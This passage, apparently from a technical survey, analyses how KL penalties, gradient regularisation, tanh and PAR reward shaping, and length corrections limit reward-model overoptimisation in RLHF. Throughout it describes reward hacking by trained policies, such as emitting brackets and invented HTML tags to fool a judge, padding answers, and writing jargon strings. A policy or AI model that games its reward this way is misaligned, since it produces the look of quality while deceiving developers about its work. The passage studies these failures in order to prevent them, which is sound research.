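The coefficient relative to the raw scores is therefore $\beta s$. A coefficient of 0.001 amounts to 0.002 on a prompt where the scores have a standard deviation of 2, and to 0.00002 where they have a standard deviation of 0.02. It would match a coefficient of 0.1 on raw scores only if the standard deviation were 100. As the policy settles on a particular kind of answer during training, its answers become more alike, so $s$ falls and the penalty weakens relative to the raw score.

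Subtracting the penalty from the reward before normalising keeps the coefficient in raw-score units, but the size of $\beta$ then has no effect when all eight answers to a prompt get the same score. Their rewards differ only by the penalty, and normalising rescales those differences to a standard deviation of 1, however small they were.

### Estimating the divergence

Computing the exact KL divergence requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, so most software estimates it from the sampled tokens alone. Let $u=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ be the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a sampled token. The three common estimators are usually labelled k1, k2 and k3.

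| Estimator | Average value | Average gradient when placed in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1: $-\log u$ | Exact | Zero |
| k2: $\tfrac12(\log u)^2$ | Approximate | Gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, as intended |
| k3: $u-1-\log u$ | Exact | Gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi)$ |

An estimator can have the right average value and still give the wrong gradient. The gradient of k1 is $\nabla\log\pi$, which averages to zero because the probabilities always sum to one. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise without penalizing the policy, even though the KL plotted during training is correct. k1 does work in the reward, because the algorithm multiplies it by $\nabla\log\pi$.

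The gradient of k3 is $(1-u)\nabla\log\pi$. The first term, $\nabla\log\pi$, again averages to zero. Averaging the second term, $-u\,\nabla\log\pi$, over the policy's tokens is the same as averaging $-\nabla\log\pi$ over the reference model's tokens, which gives the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ instead of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. *DeepSeekMath* put k3 in the loss, and other GRPO implementations have done the same.

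The table shows how much this matters for a choice between two tokens, A and B. It lists how strongly each version pulls the policy back towards the reference, measured on the log-odds of A with a coefficient of 1.

| Reference probability of A | Policy's probability of A | Exact penalty | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1.73 | 0.50 |

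In the last row, the policy has adopted something the reference model almost never writes, as happens in many exploits, and k3 pulls it back less than a third as hard as the exact penalty does. In the middle row, the policy has almost given up option B, which the reference model used half the time, and k3 pulls about 70 times as hard as the exact penalty. This makes k3 better suited to preserving old behaviour than to preventing new exploits. Nearly all of its pull in the middle row comes from the one sample in a thousand where the policy picks B, so the corrections are rare and large.

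Researchers have only recently examined these effects closely. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) cites two analyses from 2025. Shah and colleagues found that several common estimators give biased gradients, which can affect stability. Liu and colleagues (not the team behind *Skywork-Reward-V2*) found a further bias when training reuses answers from an older policy without reweighting them. NVIDIA's single update per batch should largely avoid this second bias.

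### Does the penalty protect against reward model errors?

Gao and colleagues tested KL penalties with several coefficients in their gold-model setup, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2B parameters each. At a given KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward was the same whatever the coefficient. The penalty made the run level off earlier, so they compare it to early stopping. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and true reward. They left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

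Gao's team warns that its result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's objective also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, which slows the growth of the KL divergence even without an explicit penalty. The team saw less overoptimisation with this indirect restraint than with the explicit penalty and could not explain why. NVIDIA's single-update recipe lacks this restraint.

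More recent experiments are evidence against the early-stopping account. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 policies on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with learned reward models. They stopped every run early according to its win rate on the training prompts. A tuned KL penalty still beat no penalty by 4.1 points for the 0.5B policy, 5.9 for the 1.5B and 8.6 for the 3B. If the penalty were only a form of early stopping, most of that difference should have disappeared.

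The same team ran an experiment close to the comparison missing from NVIDIA's tables, but on a different task. The policies were trained on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, with answers scored by either a program or a 1.5B language model. The language model was given the correct answer but was still easy to fool. The table shows true accuracy on test problems, in per cent.

| Policy | Reward from | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
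|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Program | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| 0.5B | Judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| 1.5B | Program | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| 1.5B | Judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

With the reliable reward, the KL penalty did not help, and the smaller policy scored 8 points lower with it. With the unreliable judge, the unpenalised 1.5B policy lost almost all its ability to solve the problems, while the penalised one improved by 18 points. In the hacked runs, the policy learned to write strings of brackets and invented HTML tags that caused the judge to misgrade its answers.

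This supports the general idea behind NVIDIA's claim, that a more accurate reward reduces the need for a penalty. It doesn't show that a 72B reward model is accurate enough. The 1.5B results don't include repeated runs. The team also used a penalty coefficient of 0.05 from other experiments, which may have been too strong for the 0.5B policy with the program's reward.

### Errors that cost little KL

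Some behaviours that score highly under a reward model add very little KL divergence. Gao et al. point out that a small, well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour considerably without increasing KL divergence much.

Length is a good example. Suppose the reference model has a 10% chance of stopping after each paragraph, so its answers average ten paragraphs. A policy that lowers this chance to 5% writes twenty. The KL divergence of each decision is

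$$0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.10}+0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0.90}=0.0167$$

The policy makes 20 such decisions per answer on average, so doubling the length adds 0.33 to the KL divergence. A coefficient of 0.1 turns this into a penalty of 0.033 points, and a coefficient of 0.001 into 0.0003 points. Any reward model that noticeably favors length raises the longer answer's score by more than that. The KL penalty in NVIDIA's 7B runs could therefore do almost nothing to prevent padding.

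Another weakness is rare, extreme errors, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses. Its result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. They become rarer at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

Suppose the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^2$, and answers with such errors are no better than average. A policy can then raise its score by occasionally writing an answer with an extremely large error.

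| Errors larger than | Chance under the reference model | Chance under the new policy | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.082 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 0.015 |

The gain rises tenfold while the KL divergence falls by more than 80%. Continuing the pattern makes the proxy reward arbitrarily large and the KL divergence arbitrarily small, with no true benefit. No KL penalty coefficient prevents this, because the normalising constant $Z$ in the formula for the optimal policy becomes infinite. By contrast, if the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the gain from error is at most 0.4 at a KL divergence of 0.082.

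Kwa's team also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach ever higher true reward. They then tested actual reward models with an adapted search method that finds token sequences with very high scores, and the tails were consistent with light-tailed error.

So the catastrophe is possible, but current reward models don't seem to produce it. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training would have to sample a one-in-a-million answer before it could reinforce it. GRPO's normalisation helps too, because an answer in a group of eight can't have an advantage above $\sqrt7$, or about 2.65, however extreme its score. The light-tailed guarantee assumes that the reward model's error is independent of the answer's quality, which isn't true of a length bias. The gold reward also fell in Gao's experiments,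 and no one has shown heavy tails there.

### The theoretical case for staying close

Tang and colleagues give the best argument for keeping the policy near its starting point. They bound the reward model's average error on the policy's current answers by

$$\text{error}\le C\,\varepsilon,\qquad C=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\left(\frac{p_{\text{policy}}}{p_{\text{train}}}\right)^2\right]}$$

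where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, and $p_{\text{policy}}$ and $p_{\text{train}}$ are the probabilities of a prompt and answer under the two distributions. $C$ equals 1 when the distributions match and grows when the policy often writes what was rare in the training data.

If training only shifts the mean of a normal distribution, $C$ equals $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. A KL divergence of 1 then multiplies the possible error by 2.7, and a divergence of 5 multiplies it by 148. The theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 the bound becomes useless beyond a divergence of 2.3. Most RLHF runs probably exceed that divergence, but their actual error may still be small.

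KL divergence is also an imperfect proxy for $C$. In the heavy-tailed example, $C$ rises from 10 to 100 between the two rows while the KL divergence falls. A penalty on the average log ratio doesn't prevent a policy from very occasionally doing something extremely unusual.

The argument also assumes that the answers in the preference data came from the reference model, which isn't true of many recipes. Ackermann's team sampled their pairs from the starting policy, so their penalty kept the policy close to the kind of answers the reward model was trained on. NVIDIA's preference pairs came from other models, so staying close to the starting policy preserves any initial mismatch between the policy's answers and the reward model's training data. Tang's team also split $C$ into one factor for prompts and one for answers. A KL penalty limits only the answer factor, so the prompt factor has to be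 limited by choosing suitable prompts.

Developers often clip the log ratio at a threshold so that a few extreme samples don't dominate the estimate. Clipping reduces noise but also changes the objective, and more data doesn't correct that change. Tang's team derive a threshold that balances the noise against the change in the objective in their bound. For a batch of 128 prompts with eight answers each, at 95% confidence, their rule clips the largest 35% of log ratios. With 10,000 prompts it clips 4%, and with 16 or fewer prompts it removes the penalty.

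They describe this as a heuristic when the threshold comes from the same batch, and their analysis covers evaluating a policy, not how training proceeds. Clipping that much seems unwise for guarding against exploits, because exploits tend to have the largest log ratios, and the penalty stops growing once an answer's log ratio passes the threshold.

### Preserving what the reward does not measure

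Even a perfectly accurate reward for chat would not measure mathematical ability or how well a model follows exact instructions, so the RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used a KL coefficient of 0.03 despite its large reward model. According to the report's general setup, however, the team removed the KL term entirely, and the stages for following instructions, multi-domain tasks and long documents set the coefficient to zero.

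The hyperparameter tables in the appendix don't resolve this apparent conflict, since they list no KL coefficient for any stage. They also give 25 steps for RLHF, while the text gives around 30. RLHF seems to be an exception to the general setup, because the report gives a specific value and a reason for it.

It is harder to say whether the penalty achieved its purpose, because the team reports no RLHF run with the coefficient at zero. The report describes the effect of RLHF on instruction following as negligible, whereas the large IFEval losses came from the first Nemotron-Cascade recipe, which had no penalty. But the later RLHF stage was also far shorter, and the team trained only in reasoning mode because including direct answers had badly damaged instruction following.

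A coefficient of 0.03 is also fairly weak on normalised advantages. Suppose one token choice makes an answer score one standard deviation higher, and training has raised its probability from 50% to 90%. The log-odds have then risen by 2.2, so an exact penalty cancels about 7% of the push towards that token ($0.03\times2.2=0.066$). With a coefficient of 0.001, it cancels 0.2%. Training for only 25 or 30 steps may have protected the other abilities more than the penalty did.

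The penalty also measures divergence only on the prompts in the training batch. During RLHF on chat, nothing directly penalises a change in how the policy solves equations, so any protection depends on chat and equation-solving sharing parameters. OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe, as Ackermann and colleagues describe it, added a more direct safeguard alongside the KL penalty by training the policy to imitate samples from its pre-training data. This was meant to prevent losses on standard language benchmarks.

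### Moving the reference, or avoiding sharp peaks

A fixed reference model becomes a heavier burden as the policy improves. Reference resets deal with this by replacing the reference with a copy of the current policy at regular intervals, every 200 steps in most of Ackermann's experiments. If the policy reached the optimum in each period, every period would multiply the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. After $i$ periods the policy would be

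$$\pi_i(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,i\,r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the same as a single run with a coefficient of $\beta/i$. Seven periods at 0.3 would correspond to a fixed coefficient of 0.043, within the range of 0.03 to 0.08 that the team searched with a 1B policy and a fixed reference. In theory, then, resets should have no advantage over a smaller coefficient.

In practice they did much better. The table shows win rates (%) against reference summaries of Reddit posts, according to an 8B gold reward model.

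| Policy | Before RLHF | Tuned KL penalty | KL penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

For Pythia 1B, no fixed coefficient reached as high a true reward as resets. Lowering the coefficient to $\beta/i$ on schedule did better than keeping it fixed but still fell short of resets. However, resets require many more training steps, and each one lets the policy drift a little further from the original model, which matters if a developer uses the penalty to preserve old abilities.

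The team's explanation is that the later part of each period moves the policy to a flatter region, where small parameter changes hardly affect the reward. They argue that many exploits are sharp peaks where, for example, a particular arrangement of tags fools the judge but a slight variation doesn't. In one of their 1B runs, the size of the gradient and the reward model's error on the policy's answers fell together late in each period.

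Gradient regularisation aims for flat regions directly. The training code computes the gradient $g$ of the loss, moves the parameters a tiny distance $\epsilon$ along it, and computes a second gradient $g'$ on the same answers. It then updates the policy with

$$g+\gamma\,\frac{g'-g}{\epsilon}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. The added term penalises large gradients. On the AlpacaFarm instructions, with a search for the best strength of each method, the win rates in per cent were:

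| Policy | Before RLHF | No penalty | KL penalty | KL with resets | Gradient regularisation, no KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

Gradient regularisation beats a KL penalty by under 2 points for the two smaller policies and by 6.4 points for the 3B one. The gap was larger on GSM8K with the weak judge, where gradient regularisation reached 41.0% accuracy against 24.2% for the 0.5B policy, and 67.8% against 55.5% for the 1.5B policy. A 0.5B policy trained with gradient regularisation and a 1.5B judge did as well as one trained with no regularisation and a 4B judge, and training took 84 minutes instead of 88. The method added little time in the mathematics runs, where the second gradient took less than a tenth of a second per step and generating the answers took 7.4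 seconds.

When the team repeated the 1.5B AlpacaFarm experiment with different reward models, gradient regularisation helped most with the least accurate one, and resets did slightly better with the most accurate one. This again fits the view that stabilisers are less necessary when rewards are better.

There are reasons not to switch to this method yet. All the policies had 3B parameters or fewer, and the AlpacaFarm answers were only about 100 tokens long. The results also depend on implementation details. In single-seed tests on the Reddit summaries, perturbing every parameter instead of only the main layers cut the best win rate from 58.4% to 53.6%. Even 58.4% is below the 62.2% that the same 1B policy reached with a tuned KL penalty, although those tests may not have used all the same settings.

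Gradient regularisation might also do little to limit answer length. Ackermann's team acknowledge that it could favour a region that is flat but wrong, though they say they know of no reward with this problem. A reward that steadily increases with length could plausibly be one, because slightly changing an answer's length barely changes its score. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Choosing and adjusting the coefficient

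A developer who copies a KL coefficient from another recipe also needs to copy that recipe's score scale, penalty placement and KL estimator, but will rarely find all three in the report. It is safer to choose a target KL divergence and then find the coefficient that produces it.

1. **Run a pilot without a penalty.** Record the judge's style-corrected rating, the KL divergence per answer, and scores on a few benchmarks from domains that the reward doesn't cover. If the rating and the other scores hold up for the full length of the run, leave the coefficient at zero.
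2. **Find the target.** If the rating peaks and then falls, take the KL divergence at the peak as the target, $K$. If another ability declines first, use the divergence at which that loss becomes unacceptable. When the rating at the peak is already good enough, keeping that checkpoint is cheaper than adding a penalty.
3. **Calculate a starting value.** For normally distributed scores, the optimal policy has a divergence of $K$ when $\beta=\sigma/\sqrt{2K}$. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores within a prompt, or 1 if the penalty is in the loss and GRPO normalises the scores. A target of 10 and a $\sigma$ of 1 give 0.22. Since training usually stops short of the optimum, this value tends to be too strong, so try a third and a tenth of it as well. Ackermann's team searched between 0.03 and 0.15 for their smaller AlpacaFarm policies, with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide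 by the standard deviation.
4. **Check the estimator.** Use k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss to penalise the intended divergence. If the software offers only k3 in the loss, expect weaker protection against rare exploits and tune the coefficient from scratch.
5. **Adjust during the run.** Double the coefficient if the divergence is more than 50% above the target at two checks in a row. Halve it if the divergence and the judge's rating have both stopped rising well below the target. Early in a run the divergence is always low, which is no reason to weaken the penalty.
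6. **Compare at equal distance.** Set the penalised run beside the pilot at the same KL divergence. If the judge's rating is no higher and the other abilities are no better preserved, the penalty is only slowing training down, and early stopping would do the same job.

If answers keep getting longer while the KL divergence stays on target, correcting the reward is a better remedy than raising the KL coefficient, because a correction can target length without holding back everything else. By the earlier estimate, the coefficient would have to be 1.5 to penalize doubling an answer's length by even half a point, and a coefficient that high would also prevent most of the useful learning.

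## Shaping the reward: bounding scores and correcting for length

Reward shaping changes the reward model's scores, whereas a KL penalty limits how far the policy can move to increase them. Developers use shaping to correct occasional scores that are far too high and scores that rise with the length of the answer. Compressing all scores into a fixed range can help with the first problem but does little about the second.

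### One extreme score in a group of eight

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA shaped the 7B reward model's scores in two steps. They normalised the scores within each group, as GRPO does, and then applied the tanh function:

$$s_i=\tanh\left(\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}\right)$$

Tanh hardly changes numbers near zero but flattens out further from zero. It turns 1 into 0.76 and 2 into 0.96, and its output never reaches 1. Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores seven of them close to 1 and the eighth at 6.0.

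| Raw score | Normalised | After tanh | Normalised again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.40 | −0.38 | −0.43 |
| 1.2 | −0.28 | −0.27 | −0.19 |
| 0.8 | −0.52 | −0.48 | −0.65 |
| 1.1 | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.31 |
| 0.9 | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.54 |
| 1.0 | −0.40 | −0.38 | −0.43 |
| 1.3 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| 6.0 | 2.63 | 0.99 | 2.61 |

If the last answer's score is too high, the policy learns from a mistake, and tanh cuts the weight of that mistake from 2.63 to 0.99. But GRPO usually normalises the rewards it receives. If it does so here, the weight goes back up to 2.61, so tanh has almost no effect. The NVIDIA report doesn't specify whether GRPO normalised the shaped rewards again. A developer who adds the formula to the reward function of a standard GRPO program will get the weights in the last column.

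Tanh does have some effect after a second normalisation if another answer also scores well. If six answers score 1, one scores 3 and one scores 6, plain GRPO gives the top two answers advantages of 0.67 and 2.44. With tanh and a second normalisation, they get 1.34 and 2.07, so the policy update depends much less on the single highest score.

GRPO's normalisation also limits outliers by itself. Call the normalised scores $z_1,\dots,z_G$. They add up to zero and their squares add up to $G$, so the largest one, $z_1$, equals minus the sum of the others. The square of a sum of $G-1$ numbers is at most $G-1$ times the sum of their squares, which gives

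$$z_1^2\le (G-1)(G-z_1^2)\quad\Rightarrow\quad z_1\le\sqrt{G-1}$$

The limit is 2.65 for eight answers. The answer scoring 6.0 already gets an advantage close to that, so a score of 600 would give it hardly any more weight. For sixteen answers the limit is 3.87. Some software divides by the sample standard deviation, which uses $G-1$ in place of $G$, and this lowers the limit for eight answers to 2.47. Wang and colleagues justify their shaping by pointing out that Bradley-Terry scores have no upper limit, but GRPO limits the advantages anyway.

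The outlier does more serious damage to the other seven answers. Without it, the best of them would have an advantage of 1.62 and the worst −1.53. With it, they get −0.22 and −0.52, so training discourages both, and the gap between them shrinks from 3.15 to 0.30. Tanh can't fix this because it is applied after the outlier has inflated the standard deviation. To prevent the problem, a developer has to limit the raw scores before computing the standard deviation.

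NVIDIA's recipe for the 72B reward model deliberately creates outliers like this by scoring answers that mix languages 10 points below the rest of the batch. If 0.8 were the lowest score in the batch, replacing the 6.0 in the example with such an answer would give it an advantage of −2.64 and the other seven advantages between 0.31 and 0.45. From that group, the policy would learn not to mix languages but would learn very little about quality. This is a reasonable tradeoff if language mixing is rare.

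### Comparing each answer with a fixed reference

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a different way to bound rewards, which they call Preference as Reward (PAR). They first published it in 2025 and later added more models and algorithms. They base it on two design principles. The reward should have a limit, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. The formula is

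$$r_{\mathrm{PAR}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m}\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the score of the policy's answer and $r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m}$ is the score of one of $M$ answers that the starting policy wrote to the same prompt. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, so the shaped reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer to the old one. An answer as good as the reference gets 0.5, and the reward approaches 1 as the lead over the reference grows.

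Subtracting the reference score also cancels any constant shared by all of a prompt's scores, as subtracting the group average does in GRPO. Fu and colleagues used ten reference answers by default, but one worked about as well. Applying the sigmoid to the raw score, without a reference, did much worse.

PAR differs from NVIDIA's tanh in using a fixed reference. The tanh method compares each answer with the group average, which rises as the policy improves, so an answer always has to beat the policy's current level, and the reward for doing so never shrinks. Under PAR, a policy that already beats its references by a wide margin can earn little more reward.

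Fu and colleagues' main argument for bounding the reward is that PPO's critic, the network that predicts the reward, learns poorly when rewards are large and erratic. Its errors then make the advantage estimates less accurate. In their runs, the critic's error was smaller and steadier with PAR.

Their mathematical results give this less support than it might seem. One theorem limits the variance of the total discounted reward to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ when every reward lies between −1 and 1, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Their experiments use a $\gamma$ of 0.999, which makes the limit 1,000,000. A simpler argument gives a much tighter limit. Leaving aside the KL penalty, PPO adds the shaped reward only once, at the end of an answer, and because that reward lies between 0 and 1, its variance can't exceed 0.25.

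The other theorem shows that the sigmoid gives the least noisy update among methods whose average reward equals the preference probability. Using that probability as the reward is therefore less noisy than using a random win or loss drawn from it. The theorem doesn't apply to tanh or raw scores, because their average rewards don't equal the preference probability.

### What PAR did in training

The first experiments used PPO with Google's Gemma2-2B as the base for both the policy and the reward model. The reward model chose correctly on about 70% of test pairs. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the policy's answers with those of the starting policy on 256 prompts, judging each pair in both orders.

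With unshaped rewards, the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate fell. Some of the resulting answers were meaningless strings of impressive technical words. When asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, one policy described Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices.

Fu and colleagues tested each principle separately. Capping the score at 5 reduced reward hacking, as did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. To test the second principle, they moved the steepest part of the sigmoid to 3 points above the reference. The shifted reward is still bounded but almost flat where training begins. The policy learned more slowly and still ended up exploiting the reward model, so bounding the reward isn't enough by itself to prevent reward hacking.

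They also compared PAR with other ways of transforming the score:

| Method | Transformation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Running normalisation | Subtract the average score so far, divide by the standard deviation | Win rate fell during the first pass over the prompts |
| Clipping | Keep the score within one standard deviation of the running average | Win rate fell during the first pass |
| Log-sigmoid | Take the logarithm of a sigmoid centred on a high reference score | Win rate fell during the first pass |
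| Min-max | Rescale between the lowest and highest scores so far | Win rate fell during the second pass |
| PAR | Sigmoid of the difference from reference answers | Win rate stayed high for both passes |

Clipping limits the reward at any one moment, but it still fails, probably because the running average rises with the policy's scores and raises the upper limit too. The log-sigmoid has an upper bound but no lower bound, so very bad scores can still produce huge negative rewards.

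On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, PAR's win rate was at least 5 percentage points above that of every competing method. In the revised paper, Fu and colleagues describe a more modest benefit. They write that PAR does little to improve a run's best checkpoint and mainly keeps the policy near its best for longer, so exactly when the developer stops training matters less.

The later experiments used a dataset of dialogues about helpfulness, four base models, and several algorithms, including advantage actor-critic (A2C), which has a critic like PPO but is simpler. The table shows approximate late-training win rates against the starting policy.

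| Base model | Algorithm | Unshaped reward | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | A2C | 40% | 74% |
| Gemma2-9B | PPO | 0% | No collapse |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PPO | Collapse | Above 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO | 52% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 84% | 81% |

GPT-5-nano judged these answers. Two of the researchers also rated 200 answers from one PAR run and found win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%.

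PAR prevented total collapse only with PPO and A2C, the algorithms with a critic. With GRPO, both Gemma policies trained without collapsing with or without reward shaping, and Qwen did slightly better without it. The Llama policy was the exception. Its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% without PAR, and PAR only slowed the decline. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the preference pairs without a reward model, reached about 74%.

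The weaker effect under GRPO makes sense, because GRPO has no critic to destabilise and normalises whatever rewards it receives. If the reference answer in the earlier example scores 1.0, PAR turns the outlier of 6.0 into 0.993, and GRPO then gives it an advantage of 2.58, almost as high as before. PAR helps more with the other seven answers. It widens the range of their advantages from 0.30 to 0.76 by limiting the outlier before GRPO calculates the standard deviation.

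All of these results come from training that also used a KL penalty and a penalty on long answers. They show what PAR adds to those penalties, and training may be less stable without them.

### Do high scores stay meaningful with a larger model?

The case for levelling off the reward depends on very high scores being a poor guide to quality. Fu and colleagues tested this by comparing the reward model's preference probability with the judge's win rate during training. The two rose together until the probability reached about 0.8, after which the link weakened. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score only 1.4 points above the reference. Beyond that, a policy's score may rise without the policy improving.

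That threshold probably depends on the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that overoptimisation sets in later with larger reward models, which suggests that their scores remain informative further from the starting policy. But nobody seems to have measured how the 0.8 threshold changes with reward model size. The reward models in the PAR experiments had between 2B and 9B parameters, and under PPO the 9B Gemma policy collapsed more severely than the 2B one. But each reward model had the same base model as its policy, so both grew together and the comparison isn't good evidence against larger reward models.

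A larger reward model could also make PAR's fixed curve a worse fit. Bradley-Terry training favours wide score gaps when one response is clearly better, so a more accurate model will tend to spread its scores further apart. The same improvement in quality might then raise the score by 4 points instead of 2, and PAR would level off too early.

A developer can measure the threshold before choosing a curve:

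1. Take answers from several checkpoints of a pilot run and pair each with a reference answer to the same prompt.
2. Group the pairs by the reward model's preference probability, for example 0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7 and so on.
3. Have an independent judge compare the answers in each pair, with a correction for style.
4. Find the point where the judge's win rate stops rising.

If the win rate keeps rising until the probability reaches 0.95, the scores are informative up to about 2.9 points above the reference. Replacing $\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$ with $\sigma(0.47(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}))$ would stretch the curve so that a score 2.9 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.8. If the win rate never stops rising, there is little reason to bound the reward.

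Bounding a reward that is still informative keeps the policy from learning the difference between good answers and very good ones. For example, four answers that score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference could all receive nearly the same bounded reward.

| Points above reference | PAR reward | GRPO advantage from raw scores | GRPO advantage from PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | −1.34 | −1.64 |
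| 5 | 0.993 | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 1.34 | 0.91 |

Differences this small would make training very slow if the algorithm didn't rescale rewards, as Razin and colleagues' bound on training time implies. GRPO restores the differences to their usual size, but unevenly. The gap between the two best answers shrinks from 0.89 to 0.23, while the gap between the two worst almost doubles. The policy therefore mainly learns to avoid its weakest answers. That is what a developer wants when high scores are unreliable, but it wastes useful information if they are accurate.

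### Length that the reward model never sees

Responses can get longer because the reward model scores long answers too highly, as NVIDIA's 7B model did. They can also get longer when the scores are accurate. If another thousand tokens of unscored reasoning improve the final answer even slightly, the score rises, and the reward doesn't penalize the extra tokens. This isn't reward hacking, because the answer really is better. A more accurate reward model doesn't remove this incentive and might strengthen it by detecting smaller improvements.

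Outputs can grow longer even without a biased reward, as happens in some training where a program checks the answers. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained a 7B reasoning model on mathematics with GRPO. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, its average output grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens while its accuracy stayed at 92.1%. This growth isn't inevitable. Outputs on the harder AIME problems became shorter in the same run, and reasoning also became shorter under NVIDIA's first Cascade recipe.

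NVIDIA has since moved to much larger reward models. The RLHF stage of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used a generative reward model with 235B parameters, 22B of them active at a time. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used one of the same size and still adjusted the rewards for length.

A fixed length limit is the simplest control, but it treats easy and hard prompts alike. A group-relative control compares each output with the others for the same prompt. One version, which Li and colleagues attribute to the reasoning model Kimi k1.5, uses the term

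$$S_i=\frac12-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the length of output $i$, and $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. For outputs of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, $S$ is 0.5, 0.25, 0 and −0.5. Kimi's version adds this term to the reward but withholds the bonus from wrong answers.

Where the reward model scores only the final answer, a developer can calculate the term separately for the two parts of the output:

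$$R_i'=R_i+\lambda_{\text{reasoning}}\,S_i^{\text{reasoning}}+\lambda_{\text{answer}}\,S_i^{\text{answer}}$$

Two coefficients let the developer discourage long reasoning without forcing the answers to be terse. However, the term can give very different scores to outputs whose lengths differ too little for a reader to notice. If the four outputs had between 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, the shortest would still get 0.5 and the longest −0.5.

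### Multiplying instead of subtracting

A more basic problem with adding a length term is that a policy can increase its total reward by writing shorter answers, even if they aren't good. Suppose a poor answer has a reward of 0.2 and is the shortest in its group, while an excellent one has a reward of 0.9 and is the longest. With a coefficient of 1, the length term adds 0.5 to the first and subtracts 0.5 from the second, so the totals are 0.7 and 0.4 and the policy learns to prefer the poor answer. A smaller coefficient fixes this example, but the worse answer can still win when rewards are close together. Li and colleagues tried several coefficients in an additive scheme, and each time the outputs quickly became shorter while the task reward declined. Kimi's version collapsed in their training setup.

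Their alternative, group relative reward rescaling, multiplies the reward by a factor that falls with length:

$$R_i'=\frac{R_i}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the average length in the group, and $\alpha$, which they set to 0.33, controls how strongly length reduces the reward. In the same group of four, the average length is 2,750 tokens, so the shortest output keeps 89% of its reward and the longest keeps 62.5%. The poor answer now gets a reward of 0.18 and the excellent one gets 0.56.

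Multiplication only works if the reward is positive. A raw Bradley-Terry score can be negative, and multiplying a score of −2 by 0.75 raises it to −1.5. The method would then reward bad answers for being long. Adding a constant to all the scores would also change the result, although the constant has no meaning. Li and colleagues avoided both problems in their RLHF experiments by first applying PAR's sigmoid with a single reference answer. Bounding is therefore part of this length correction as well as protection against outliers.

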